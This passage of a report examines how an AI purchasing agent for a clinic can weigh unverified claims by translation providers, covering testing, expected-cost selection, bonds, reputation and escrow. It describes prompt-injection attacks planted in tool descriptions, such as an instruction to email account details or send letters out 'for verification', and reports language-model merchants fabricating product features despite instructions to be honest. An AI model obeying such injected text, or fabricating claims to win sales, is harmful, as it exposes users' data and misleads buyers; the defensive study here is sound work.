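The argument is correct for a model that hides perfectly, but real ones may sometimes be caught. Suppose a dishonest service fails a share s of tests. After n clean tests, the odds that the service is dishonest are multiplied by (1 − s)ⁿ. If s is 1%, 300 clean tests cut the odds to about a twentieth of their starting value, but if s is zero, the odds stay the same however many tests the buyer runs. The buyer doesn't know s, and a determined cheat will try to lower it.

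The reseller audits suggest that many providers don't try very hard to hide what they are running, since simple questions exposed 11 of 24 models. But those counts can't include providers that hid it successfully. Clean test results therefore give a buyer some protection against careless or lazy providers, and much less against one with a strong reason to deceive that particular buyer.

Most of the clinic's fields are of the narrower kind. An error rate is a bounded claim that trial letters can test directly. "Keeps no data" claims an absence, but it is about the company's storage, not the model's hidden aims, so examining the model's internal activity wouldn't help either. Seth and Sankarapu also discuss AI control, which limits the damage a system can do whether or not it is trustworthy. This is often cheaper for a buyer than proof, and the clinic could do it by removing names and addresses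 from the letters.

### When to check again

Zhang and colleagues warn that passing a test once doesn't show that a service stays the same afterwards. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) found that hosts of the same open model differed in quality from task to task and drifted over time. A version number helps only if the provider updates it, and *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) notes that hosts may quantize or retrain a model without changing its name.

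After a known change of model, the count of clean letters should restart from zero, because 3,000 clean letters from the old model are little evidence about the new one. For unannounced changes, the clinic needs a cheap way to detect them. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) describe one in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They request a single token and record the probabilities that the model assigned to the possible answers. This method can detect a single step of extra training at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods, but only if the provider makes the probabilities available.

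A translation service probably won't, so the clinic can instead resend a small set of invented letters every month and compare the translations with earlier ones. Wording varies a little from run to run even when nothing has changed, so the clinic should first measure that normal variation. A difference larger than that is a reason to run the full test.

| Field | Strongest available check | What can still go wrong | Check again when |
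|---|---|---|---|
| Data retention | Outside audit of deletion, including backups and subcontractors; if offered, an attested enclave that alone can decrypt the letters | Someone keeps a copy outside the system that the auditor or enclave covers | The storage, subcontractors or terms change, or the audit gets old |
| Model identity | Attestation that ties each answer to the model's hash; otherwise, comparison with the official model | The hardware has a flaw, or the provider recognises the test | The model, version or host changes, or the monthly results shift |
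| Error rate | Trial letters hidden among real ones, with the limit from the 3/n rule | Errors are very rare, or affect letters unlike those tested | The model, language pair or type of letter changes |
| Permissions | The clinic's own access settings, tested by attempting forbidden actions on a copy of its records | The service misuses data on its own servers | Either side adds a tool, a login or a software update |

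## Choosing a service when claims differ in proof

The clinic's agent now has three offers and some idea of how much evidence supports each claim. B has the best evidence but is also the most expensive. The procedure below for choosing among them uses ordinary expected-cost reasoning, adjusted for the mistakes that language models tend to make.

### A selection procedure

1. Drop every service that misses a hard requirement. For the clinic, that means a retention period longer than a day, or a compulsory field that is still blank after the agent has asked once.
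2. Discount each remaining claim by estimating the probability that it is false. An unsupported claim gets a higher probability than one an outside auditor has checked.
3. Calculate each service's expected cost, which is its price plus the average loss from the ways it could go wrong, and pick the lowest.
4. Give the winner only the access it needs. The translator gets the letters, with names removed if possible, and one payment of a fixed amount. It gets no login to the patient records.
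5. If the worst plausible loss exceeds a set limit, ask a person before sending any data or money.

The agent needs its language model only to turn each provider's text into fields. Ordinary software can then apply the limits and do the arithmetic, so praise in the text can't affect those steps.

Step 5 uses the worst loss, not the expected loss, because the expected loss depends on how much the agent believes the provider. A provider that lied convincingly could push the expected loss below the limit and avoid human review.

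### The translation job in numbers

All the figures here are assumptions. A leak of the letters would cost the clinic $10,000. A service that keeps the letters leaks them with probability 5%, and a service that deletes them never does. A's provider has now answered "0 days" but offered no evidence, and the clinic puts the chance that this is false at 10%. For B, whose audit covered deletion, it puts the chance at 2%. C's provider never answered, so the clinic assumes that C keeps everything. Then

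expected cost = price + P(service keeps the letters) × 0.05 × $10,000

| Service | Price | Chance it keeps the letters | Expected loss from a leak | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 | 10% | $50 | $70 |
| B | $50 | 2% | $10 | $60 |
| C | $30 | 100% | $500 | $530 |

B is the best choice, by $10 in expected cost. C would already have been excluded at step 1, and its expected cost shows that the clinic loses little by leaving it out.

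An agent that accepted every claim would choose A, at $20. An agent that discounted A's and B's claims properly but read C's blank as "keeps nothing" would put C at $30 and choose it, because C's provider had made no claim for the agent to discount.

The choice also depends on how much a leak would cost. If a leak costs L dollars, A's expected cost is 20 + 0.005L and B's is 50 + 0.001L, so A is the better buy when L is below $7,500. A leaked batch of hotel reviews would cost less than that, so B's audit wouldn't be worth an extra $30.

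The 10% and 2% are rough guesses, so the clinic should work out how wrong they would have to be to change the result. If everything else stays the same, A overtakes B when the chance that A's claim is false drops below 8%, or when B's rises above 4%. The guesses could easily be off by that much, so the choice between A and B is close. The case against C is much stronger, because C would beat B only if the chance that it keeps the letters were below 6%, which is hard to believe of a provider that won't answer the question.

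The clinic may do better by reducing the loss than by studying the claims more closely. Suppose that removing names and addresses cut the cost of a leak to $1,000. A would then come to $25 and B to $51, and the clinic would save money by choosing A as long as removing the names cost less than $35. (Medical letters often identify people in other ways, so the real reduction could be smaller.)

If the limit at step 5 were $5,000, a staff member would have to approve the purchase whichever service won, because even B could cause a $10,000 leak. If the job recurs every month, that person could approve B once for a fixed number of letters. A clinic that couldn't survive a large loss should also enter a figure above $10,000 for a leak, because a rare disaster can have the same expected cost as a small, regular expense.

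### Ranking risky tools lower

An agent that searches a registry compares only the services on its shortlist, so the program that draws up the shortlist affects the agent's risk before any comparison starts. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*, reorder the candidates with two small trained networks. One estimates how relevant a tool t is to a request q, and the other estimates how risky the tool is. The tool's score is

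s(q, t) = relevance(q, t) − λ × risk(t)

where a larger λ gives risk more weight. An optional filter then applies fixed rules, including a limit of one tool of medium or higher risk in the top five.

The risk network was trained on 6,108 tools labelled from 1 (only reads data) to 5 (could cause large-scale harm). Three AI systems, Claude Code, Codex and Qwen, assigned the labels from each tool's name and description, and the researchers settled cases where the labels differed by two or more levels. A human expert who independently labelled 150 of the tools chose the same level for only 60% of them. The larger disagreements were mainly over tools with vague descriptions of access to personal, financial or health data, which the expert rated riskier.

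The labels ultimately depend on text that providers wrote, so a vague or falsely reassuring description could give a tool a low risk score. This is a serious weakness for a clinic. Li and colleagues didn't test descriptions written to get a low score.

The table shows their results for 1,000 requests to a library of 2,032 tools.

| Ranking method | Share of top-five places taken by tools of medium or higher risk | Requests needing such a tool where a correct one reached the top five |
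|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | 18.8% | 66.0% |
| Relevance and risk | 13.8% | 50.6% |
| The same, with scores shared between related tools | 14.5% | 48.9% |
| The same, with the rule filter | 7.3% | 39.7% |

The full method cut exposure to risky tools by more than half, but it also removed many that the agent needed. The figures imply that roughly nine-tenths of the reduction came from requests that required a risky tool. For other requests, risky tools held only 2.6% of the top five places to begin with, so there was little to remove.

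Li and colleagues didn't run the tools, so they don't report how many tasks an agent would have failed. The number could be large, because an agent can't finish a task if the tool it needs isn't on the shortlist.

### Withholding risky tools until the agent has permission

In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) hide a risky tool until the agent needs it and has permission to use it. They apply least privilege, an old computer security principle that a program should hold only the authority its current task requires.

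For each tool, the buyer records what the tool needs before it can run, what it produces, how risky it is, and what authorisation it requires. Before every step, the software looks for the chain of tools that reaches the goal with the lowest score, where

score = number of tools + λ × total risk

Low-risk tools add 0 to the total risk, medium-risk tools add 1 and high-risk tools add 4. The software shows the model only the next step in the chain, and leaves out any medium- or high-risk tool that lacks authorisation. Instead, it offers a step that could supply the authorisation, such as asking the user to confirm a payment. If no such step exists, it stops and asks for help.

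The risk labels here come from the buyer's side. Two annotators labelled 100 tools by whether each action was reversible, visible to outsiders or able to transfer value, and used the higher risk label when they disagreed.

The main test used 182 simulated tasks and a simple program that obeyed any malicious instruction it could carry out. In 80 of the tasks, a risky tool looked useful before the agent had permission to use it, and the researchers planted instructions in emails and files to misuse such tools. Every attack succeeded when all the tools were visible. When the software showed only the next tool the task needed, but ignored risk, 25% of attacks succeeded. With the full method, no attacks succeeded and the program still completed every task. Seven real models, including Claude Opus 4 and Amazon's Nova Pro, had the same attack success rates of 25% and zero under these two methods.

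Task success fell when λ was too low. At λ = 0.5, the software kept choosing short, risky routes that the agent had no permission to take. Half of the tasks that required authorisation failed, and overall success dropped to 89%.

The zero success rate is less impressive than it sounds, because an agent can't call a tool that the software doesn't offer. The 25% only reflects how Iyer and Babu built the tasks, 20 of which contained a risky shortcut. A more informative test let the attackers' text determine the authorisation, and the success rate rose back to 25%.

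The clinic's software could hide the payment tool until it has a record that the seller's retention evidence passed inspection. Only the clinic's own check should be able to create that record. Otherwise, A could make the tool available just by writing "retention verified" in its card.

### Descriptions that steer the agent without being chosen

A malicious description can do harm even if the agent buys from someone else. In an example from *Think Twice Before You Act*, a user asks an agent to transfer money between two accounts. The description of a backup tool includes an instruction to email the account details to an outside address before making any transfer. The agent sends the email, though it never uses the backup tool. In the same way, A's card could include an instruction to send a few letters to an address for "verification", and the clinic's agent might obey it before choosing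 B.

The paper's defence, Tool-Guard, uses a language model rather than risk labels to check each proposed action before it happens. The model assesses whether the tool suits the task and whether details such as an email address come from the user or from earlier results. If the action fails this check, Tool-Guard moves the tool (here, the email sender) to a separate list and plans again, considering each list on its own. The agent can still send emails, but the backup tool's description should no longer influence when it does so or to whom.

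The researchers tested this on 97 banking, messaging, travel and office tasks, after adding malicious instructions to about 40% of the tool descriptions. With GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell from 43.3% to 2.1%. Without an attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 76.3% to 72.2%, a loss of four tasks, which is about the normal variation between runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed more tasks with the defence than without it.

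Separating the lists mainly preserves the agent's usefulness. Without separate lists, the checks stopped just as many attacks, but the agent completed only 55.7% of tasks when nobody was attacking. The checker also blocked some legitimate requests that resembled an attack, such as summarising an article and sending it to a colleague. Tasks took about 3.7 times as long on GPT-4o mini. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

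A developer who copies the design should check how it separates the two lists. The main text describes two independent planning calls, but the prompt in the appendix contains both lists, with an instruction not to mix them. With that prompt, a malicious description would still be in the model's context.

For a simple purchase, the clinic can get similar protection with a simpler setup. A model without any tools can read one card at a time and fill in the fields, and ordinary software can compare the results. The model that reads A's text then can't see B's card or use the clinic's email tool.

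### What providers change once they know the rule

The three offers have stayed fixed so far, but providers can change them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with a school that admits pupils partly by counting the books in their homes, because it has learned that children from homes with many books do well. Parents respond by filling their attics with books nobody reads. Once parents have a reason to inflate the count, it no longer predicts success.

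Hardt and colleagues model this as a game, which fits a buyer and its providers well:

1. The buyer publishes a rule f that gives each description +1 (accept) or −1 (reject).
2. A provider whose true features are x can present features y instead, at a cost c(x, y). It chooses y to maximise f(y) − c(x, y). Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so it will pay any cost below 2.
3. The buyer does well if its decisions match what the providers' true features deserved.

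For some kinds of cost, the researchers can say what the buyer's best rule looks like. Suppose that raising feature i by one unit costs αᵢ, and that a provider can offset this by lowering other features:

c(x, y) = max(0, Σ αᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ))

Two providers with the same total Σ αᵢxᵢ can then reach any given description at the same cost, so no rule can separate them. The buyer therefore loses nothing by scoring providers on this total, which weights each field in proportion to the cost of faking it, and accepting every provider above a threshold. It sets the threshold high enough to allow for the faking it expects.

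Under such a rule, "world-class" would carry no weight, because anyone can write it, and an unsupported claim of "0 days" would carry very little. A deletion audit that the clinic can find on the auditor's own website would carry a lot, since a provider would have to deceive or corrupt the auditor to fake it.

Hardt and colleagues tried the idea on 7,076 posts from a Brazilian review site, half of them spam. They assumed spammers would be reluctant to make changes that hurt their business, such as removing a web link, but more willing to make changes such as using more words. Their classifier beat a standard one when simulated spammers adapted to it, even if the spammers adapted only a little and the assumptions were partly wrong.

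The exact result depends on a convenient formula for the cost of changing a description. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that under this formula, at least one of any two descriptions can be changed into the other for free, which seems unrealistic. With general cost functions, even a close approximation to the best rule can be too hard to compute.

The clinic should first choose the fields that are relevant to the harm, then weight them by how hard they are to fake. A large head office, for example, is hard to fake but is no evidence that a company deletes letters.

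A certificate's value as proof depends on how much it would cost a provider whose claim is false to get it. If every provider could buy the same certificate for $500, the price would keep out small companies, not dishonest ones. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, note that a feature people can change may even improve predictions if those the decision-maker wants to accept can change it more easily than others can.

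Some changes are also real improvements. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) separates changes that make someone better qualified from changes that only raise a score, and *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (2021) argues that it is often worth rewarding features that are easy to improve. If C's provider reads the clinic's rule and starts deleting letters within a day, the rule has improved the service, as intended.

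### Publishing the rule or keeping it private

Publishing the rule for choosing a service helps honest providers see what to improve, but it also shows dishonest ones what to fake. Keeping the rule secret may not prevent faking because, as Hardt and colleagues point out, rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from past decisions. Attackers in the ToolTweak experiments also did well without seeing the requests or the rival tools.

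The best measurement of how much accuracy a model loses when its decision rule is published comes from Kenya, where Björkegren and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,557 people. A phone app paid users if their habits resembled those of, for example, a high earner. The researchers first measured how hard each habit was to change by paying people to change it. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, which depend on other people. When participants learned the rule, ordinary models predicted 23% less well on average, while models that accounted for these differences in difficulty predicted only about 8% less well.

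Keeping a decision rule secret can also make decisions less accurate. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) simulated loan decisions using 20,222 records from the lending site Prosper. Their lender used one of Hardt and colleagues' rules, which sets a high bar on the assumption that good applicants will adjust their applications too. When the lender hid the rule, applicants had to guess it from other people's results, and many changed the wrong things. The lender's error rate rose by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few results, and by about 4 points even when each had seen 4,096. Among good applicants who would have passed under a published rule, about half failed when they had few results to learn from.

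These studies are compatible. In Kenya, people who didn't know the rule had little information to act on, while the loan applicants tried to meet a hidden rule and often guessed wrong. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases where hiding the rule helped the lender. AI providers are probably more like the loan applicants, since they can test their descriptions on the same public models that buying agents use.

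A buyer also has to stick to its rule. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show mathematically that a decision-maker can do better by committing to give manipulable data less weight than they seem to deserve. Once the low weight has discouraged faking and made the data more reliable, the decision-maker will be tempted to raise it, but that would make faking worthwhile again. A buyer that uses fixed weights in a program is more firmly committed than one that has a language model judge the evidence afresh for each purchase.

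The clinic should publish the fields, their units, the hard limits and the kinds of evidence it accepts, because an honest provider can't otherwise know that "0 days" has to cover its subcontractors. It should keep its trial letters and the dates of its checks private so that providers can't prepare for them.

No provider will redesign its card to win a single $50 job. But when thousands of buyers use the same agent with the same rule, a false claim can win a provider a lot of business at little cost. One way to make false claims expensive is for providers to post bonds, which they forfeit if a claim proves false.

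## Reputation, bonds and penalties for false disclosures

A provider that would forfeit a bond if a claim proved false has a reason to tell the truth. Some providers have a reason even without a bond, under conditions that economists have worked out.

### Why careful providers may leave the market

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) describes a used-car market in which sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers don't. The market for translation services could work the same way. Suppose half the services delete patients' letters and have total costs of $45 a batch, while the other half keep the letters and have total costs of $10. A clinic would pay up to $60 a batch for a service that deletes the letters and up to $20 for one that keeps them.

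If the clinic can't tell careful providers from careless ones, it will pay at most the average, $40. That doesn't cover a careful provider's costs, so the careful providers leave. The clinic then realises that only careless ones remain and pays no more than $20. A price of $50 would have suited both the clinic and a careful provider, but they can no longer make that deal.

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence described how a good seller can set itself apart by doing something that a bad seller would find too expensive to copy. His example was education, which can show employers that a worker is able, even if the worker learned nothing useful, as long as studying is easier for able people. A deletion audit could work the same way, because passing it costs less for a service that already deletes letters.

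### When silence counts as bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that sellers may voluntarily disclose even unflattering facts. Suppose five services keep letters for 0, 1, 7, 30 and 90 days. Each can prove its period for free or stay silent, but none can lie.

If all five services stay silent, a buyer expects the average period, about 26 days. The 0-, 1- and 7-day services can all do better by disclosing. Silence then means either 30 or 90 days, an average of 60, so the 30-day service discloses too. Only the 90-day service has nothing to gain by disclosing, and buyers can infer its period from its silence.

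The result depends on several assumptions:

- Providers can't make false claims, for example because buyers can check every claim.
- Proving a claim costs nothing.
- Buyers know that the provider has the information.
- Buyers notice silence and assume the worst.

The first assumption fails when services write their own retention claims. The service that keeps data for 90 days can write "0 days" like everyone else instead of leaving the field blank, so the buyer learns little from either a claim or a blank.

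The other assumptions are also doubtful. An audit costs money, so a decent provider may skip it. C's provider may not know how long its supplier keeps the letters. And a buying agent may read a blank as "no risk".

The clinic treats a blank as "kept indefinitely", which follows Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning and protects it from C. But if a buyer penalises blanks and never penalises false entries, providers will learn to fill in the blank with whatever answer gets them accepted, as websites did under Internet Explorer's cookie rule.

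### The lemons model applied to agents

Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, applies Akerlof's argument to networks of AI agents. He proves that if descriptions are free to write and nobody can check them, buyers can't use them to tell reliable providers from unreliable ones, because every provider would switch to whichever description earned the most trust. No provider would then pay to become reliable, because buyers would treat reliable and unreliable providers the same.

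His remedy is a "Trust Layer", software that sits between the buying agent and a protocol such as MCP or A2A. Each provider would state how often its service succeeds, the test and version used, and the date the claim expires. Buyers could check this claim by setting tasks with known answers or by relying on an outside tester, who would publish enough detail for others to repeat the test. The layer would also record the outcome of each job and discard old evidence when the provider changed its model.

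Mittal also works out when a credential, such as a passed test, separates the two kinds of provider. Let g be the extra revenue from being thought reliable, h the cost of the credential to a reliable provider, and c the additional cost to an unreliable one. The credential works when

h ≤ g and h + c > g

Suppose a reputation for reliability is worth $100 a month and the credential costs a reliable provider $40. The credential separates reliable providers from unreliable ones only if an unreliable provider would have to spend more than $100 to get it.

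Mittal illustrates this with a simulation in which reliable providers succeed 92% of the time and unreliable ones 55%. Without the layer, the share of providers that invested in reliability fell from half to almost none within a few rounds. With the layer, and c set at 1.5 times g, the share settled at 58%. The simulation used no language model, and Mittal chose the success rates and costs, so it only confirms that the mathematics works as stated. Nobody has yet built the layer.

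He accepts that it can't help where no task can test a claim, or where providers can easily switch identities. The clinic's main worry is retention, which no task can test, so the clinic needs an audit or a penalty.

### How large a bond has to be

Suppose a false claim earns a provider g if nobody detects it. If someone does, with probability q, the provider earns nothing and loses a bond B. On average, lying brings in

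(1 − q)g − qB

This is negative, so that lying doesn't pay, when

B > g(1 − q)/q

The table applies this to a lie worth $1,000.

| Chance of detection (q) | The bond must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1% | $99,000 |
| 5% | $19,000 |
| 20% | $4,000 |
| 50% | $1,000 |

If a provider can keep what it earned from a false disclosure before it was caught, the bond needed to deter it must exceed that gain divided by the probability of detection. For a gain of $1,000, the bond must exceed $20,000 if the probability is 5% and $5,000 if it is 20%.

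Better audits and tests, which raise q, can therefore replace most of the bond. This helps honest providers, who also have to lock up the money. If capital costs 5% a year, a $19,000 bond costs an honest provider $950 a year, nearly as much as a dishonest one would have earned from the lie. A 1% chance each year of losing the bond because a true claim is wrongly found false would add an average of $190 a year. With a $4,000 bond, the two costs total $240 a year.

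Buyers can also raise q by pooling what they learn. Suppose a lie about retention earns A $20 from each clinic, and each clinic has a 1% chance of discovering it. A clinic acting alone would need a bond of more than $1,980. If 100 clinics share their findings and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one discovers the lie is 63%. A single bond of about $1,155 would then deter A from lying to all of them, if A also had to refund all 100. In practice the chances won't be fully independent, because clinics that run the same checks will miss the same things.

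A bond can deter carelessness as well as dishonesty if providers forfeit it for a false disclosure whether or not they meant to mislead. A provider with $4,000 at stake has good reason to ask its model supplier how long the supplier keeps the letters. This could matter a lot, since carelessness seems to explain many of the false labels on phone apps.

The formula is hard to apply because nobody knows q, the probability that a false claim is caught, for retention claims. Deterrence depends on the provider's own estimate of q, which may be too low. Someone independent of both sides also has to decide whether a claim was false, since a buyer who receives the forfeited bond would gain from a false accusation. Legal penalties can add to B, the amount a provider loses if caught, but only where a buyer can enforce them.

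### Where ratings come from

A good reputation can work like a bond, because a provider caught lying loses future sales. Mittal gives a rough formula for the value of that loss:

q × g × δ/(1 − δ)

Suppose being trusted earns a provider an extra $100 a month, and the provider values next month's income at 95% of this month's. If a lie has a 5% chance of being caught and permanently ending that extra revenue, the expected loss is worth about $95, slightly less than one month's gain from lying. At 20% it is worth $380, which should deter most liars. This only works if the provider can't escape its record by changing its name.

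AI services have few useful ratings so far. Ramji and colleagues report that ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard that lets customers rate agents, had gathered fewer than 4,000 ratings. Another option is to pay an outsider to judge each job, but the minimum fee can be $1, a hundred times the typical x402 payment. Registries can also rank services by how much customers use them. Usage data is free to collect, but a provider can pay itself to raise its rank, and Ramji and colleagues cite research that puts the cost of manipulating a median reputation at $0.0027.

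### Fake identities and fresh starts

In a *Sybil attack*, someone creates many fake identities to gain influence. A provider can post praise from fake customers, or sell under many names and abandon each one when its ratings fall.

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market with language models as buyers and sellers. Twelve seller accounts offered cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. One dishonest seller ran three, six or nine of the accounts and advertised poor cars as better ones. An account's reputation was the share of favourable votes among its last ten. When one of the dishonest seller's accounts fell below 0.3, the seller retired it and opened a new one, which started at 0.8.

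Karten and colleagues tried Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as buyers. With three fake accounts, the dishonest seller took less than 5% of revenue whichever model was buying. With nine, it took between 10% and 17%, a modest share for a seller running three quarters of the accounts. But the buyers protected themselves partly by buying less, making about six bids a round when there were nine fake accounts, down from about ten when there were three.

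Honest sellers kept nearly perfect reputations, while the fake accounts' reputations fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. Buyers made poor use of this difference. In a test with six fake accounts and Gemini buyers, telling the buyers to compare each price with the claimed quality and to watch for misleading sellers cut the dishonest seller's revenue share by about 30%. Further training of a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, raised the share of fake listings it detected from 88% to 92%.

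The result depends heavily on the starting reputation of 0.8, which made a new account look much better than one already in use. The buyers also learned each car's true quality right after the purchase and could base their votes on it, whereas a clinic may never learn that a provider kept its letters.

### Penalties based on complaints

A marketplace usually can't check every claim, but it can count complaints. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a penalty that uses nothing else. (They are a different team from the one that studied over-privileged tools.)

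The simulated merchants were language models selling products from real catalogues. Each model saw its rivals' listings but only part of its own product's record, and then wrote a listing. Under pressure to win sales, the models fabricated at rates of 63% to 80%, even when instructed to be honest. Four models acting as buyers, all from 2024 or 2025, preferred a listing with one made-up feature at least 80% of the time.

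In each round, a merchant's reputation r, which runs from 0 to 1, falls by

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

where D is the share of customers who complain, τ is an allowance for mistaken complaints, and c and λ set how severe the penalty is. The allowance protects honest merchants. They kept all their sales under this rule, but only 89% when the researchers removed the allowance. Three established reputation formulas left honest merchants with 96%.

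The λr term penalises trusted merchants more, on the theory that customers examine their claims less and so complain less often about each lie. With λ set to about 3.6, a merchant with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much per excess complaint as one with no reputation. Yang and colleagues assumed the size of this effect and didn't measure it.

The penalty protected customers by reducing dishonest merchants' sales, but it hardly changed what the merchants wrote by itself. They became more honest only when software on the merchant's side responded to a fall in reputation by adding an instruction for the model to reconsider its recent behaviour. When the instruction stayed in place for the rest of the run, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two open-weight models, and by 17 and 34 points in GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A marketplace can't add this instruction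 to a vendor's agent, but a vendor losing sales might add it.

The reputation system fails when misled customers complain hardly more often than satisfied ones, as is probably the case with false claims about data retention. Clinics would complain about A's bad translations, but they could learn little from A's reputation about what happens to the letters.

### When a good reputation makes cheating tempting

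A provider with a good reputation has more future business to lose by cheating, but it also has more to steal now. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this trade-off. In each period, a provider either serves its customers honestly for a fee or takes part of what they have entrusted to it and starts again with a damaged or new identity.

In the standard example, a provider earns 6 cents per period for every dollar of business it handles, or can steal 70 cents of that dollar once. If it values each period's income at 90% of the previous period's, its honest fees are worth 0.06/(1 − 0.9), or 60 cents. That is less than it could steal, so cheating becomes more tempting as its reputation brings in more business. For a more patient provider, with a figure of 95%, the honest fees are worth $1.20, and a better reputation makes cheating less tempting. These calculations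 leave out the cost of starting again, which matters less as the business grows, and assume that each job changes a reputation only slightly.

A stake, a bond that grows with the amount of business, can persuade the impatient provider to be honest. If the provider forfeits 20 cents per dollar of business for cheating, the theft is worth only 50 cents. If locking up the stake costs 3% of its value per period, the honest fees are still worth 54 cents, so honesty becomes slightly more attractive as the provider grows.

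Gatta and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a larger stake never increases an honest provider's effort on quality and may reduce it, because extra business becomes less profitable. They recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating.

They also find that providers generally cheat in fewer situations if they have to start again under a new identity than if they keep part of their old record. New identities helped the cheat in Agent Bazaar, but the two markets treat newcomers differently. A new identity starts with a reputation of 0.01 in this model and 0.8 in Agent Bazaar.

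The model assumes that cheating always damages the provider's reputation. If a provider secretly keeps patient letters and nobody finds out, its reputation gives it even less reason to be honest than these calculations suggest.

### Ratings built from payments

Ramji and colleagues try to make it expensive for providers to fake customers. Their system, Anduin, rates providers separately for each buyer, using only past payments. A provider scores well with a buyer if other customers of the buyer's existing suppliers also pay that provider.

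An attacker whose fake customers pay its fake service loses little more than the transaction fees, since it keeps the money. But those payments count only if the fake customers also pay services that the clinic already uses, and the attacker can't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that a fake service's score can't exceed the total the attacker has paid to honest services, no matter how many fake customers it creates. The proof assumes that the attacker doesn't already control one of the clinic's suppliers.

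The researchers tested the idea on 90 days of real x402 payments, using 813 buyers who went on to pay a provider that was new to them. Each buyer had 381 candidates on average. They checked how often each method ranked the buyer's actual choice first, and calculated what an attacker would have to spend to promote a fake service to all 813 buyers.

| Ranking based on | Actual choice ranked first | Cost to reach first place | Cost to reach the top 25 |
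|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of customers who share a supplier with the buyer | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Spending by those customers | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Anduin's best version | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Anduin predicted purchases about as well as the best simple method and cost 23 times as much to manipulate. The $8,259 is 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in those 90 days.

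The protection is weaker if a buying agent's model chooses from a shortlist of 25, because the attacker then needs only $554 to get onto every buyer's list. It is also weaker if the attacker targets only the largest customer, which had spent $12,612. Reaching first place for that buyer costs $291, so the attack would pay for itself if it won 3% of such spending.

Anduin also predicts what buyers will buy next, not whether a provider is honest. A service that secretly keeps letters would score as well as an equally popular one that deletes them. Some of the purchases it predicts may not be real, since Ling and colleagues found that most x402 payments stay within groups of linked wallets.

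The studies differ in how much of their evidence comes from real markets.

| Study | Real | Simulated or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Mittal | Nothing | Providers, prices and tests |
| Karten and colleagues | Decisions by current language models | The cars, the market and the fraud |
| Yang and colleagues | Product catalogues, listings by language models | Complaints, reputations and sales |
| Gatta and colleagues | Nothing | Everything |
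| Ramji and colleagues | 90 days of payments | The attackers |

None of them measured whether a bond or a rating made real providers describe their risks more truthfully.

### Escrow and insurance

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for handling money when an agent's work may go wrong. The standard borrows from industries such as construction, where a contractor often has to provide a bond that pays out if the building isn't finished.

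Both sides first sign an agreement that sets out the task, the fee, the deadline and how to judge success. The remaining steps depend on whether the customer has to risk more than the fee.

For a job such as writing a report, the customer puts the fee in *escrow*, meaning a third party holds it until an evaluator has checked the work. The third party then pays the provider or refunds the customer.

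If the provider needs to handle the user's money, an insurer can join the agreement. In one example, a user wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars. The insurer charges the user $0.20 and requires the provider to deposit $1. If the exchange fails in a way the policy covers, the provider can lose its deposit and the insurer covers the user's loss up to a limit. If the provider refuses to pay the deposit, the job can go ahead only if a person explicitly accepts the risk.

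Escrow would help the clinic with bad translations, which staff can spot before releasing the fee. It would do little about retention, because any evidence that A kept the letters would probably appear months after the clinic had paid. Even if the third party held the fee until then, A would lose only the fee and the cost of its work. In the bond formula, B would be close to zero, so lying would still be profitable unless A was almost certain to be caught.

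Insurance fits better, at least in theory. Hua and colleagues suggest a premium equal to the expected loss that the provider's deposit doesn't cover, plus a margin for the insurer's costs and profit. If an insurer agreed with the clinic's estimates and neither provider paid a deposit, A would still cost $70 and B $60, before the insurer's margin. But the insurer would bear the cost if the estimates were too low. An insurer with many customers would also have more data than one clinic and a strong reason to investigate A.

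The standard mainly covers financial losses. Hua and colleagues think that extending it to other kinds of harm is straightforward but depends heavily on the case. If patients' letters leak, for example, an insurer can pay for notifying the patients without being able to restore their privacy.

### Small and new providers

The strongest objection to bonds and long records is that they favour companies that are already large. A bond that costs $950 a year is trivial for a big translation firm but could take about a fifth of the profit of one that earns $5,000. Hua and colleagues build a similar problem into their simulation. They assume, rather than measure, that a provider's chance of agreeing to a deposit falls from 90% when the deposit is tiny to 10% when it equals the full amount at risk. Records also put new companies at a disadvantage. In Anduin, for example, a new service has no rating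 until one of the relevant customers buys from it.

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) suggest in *AgentReputation* that new providers could offer larger stakes, begin with tasks in an isolated environment, or complete demonstration tasks, but they haven't tested any of these. Larger stakes would make entry harder for a newcomer with little money, so the other two look more promising. The clinic could give a new service invented letters at first, and then 20 real ones with the names removed. Small jobs also need smaller bonds. If a lie could earn only $10, a bond of just over $190 would be enough if the chance of detection were 5%.

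Chishti and colleagues also want a separate record for each type of work. In their example, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks, and a newer one has done far fewer but has passed expert review on security audits. The newer agent is the better choice for a security audit, but a single overall score would favour the first. Separate records would also help a small firm that translates only medical letters.

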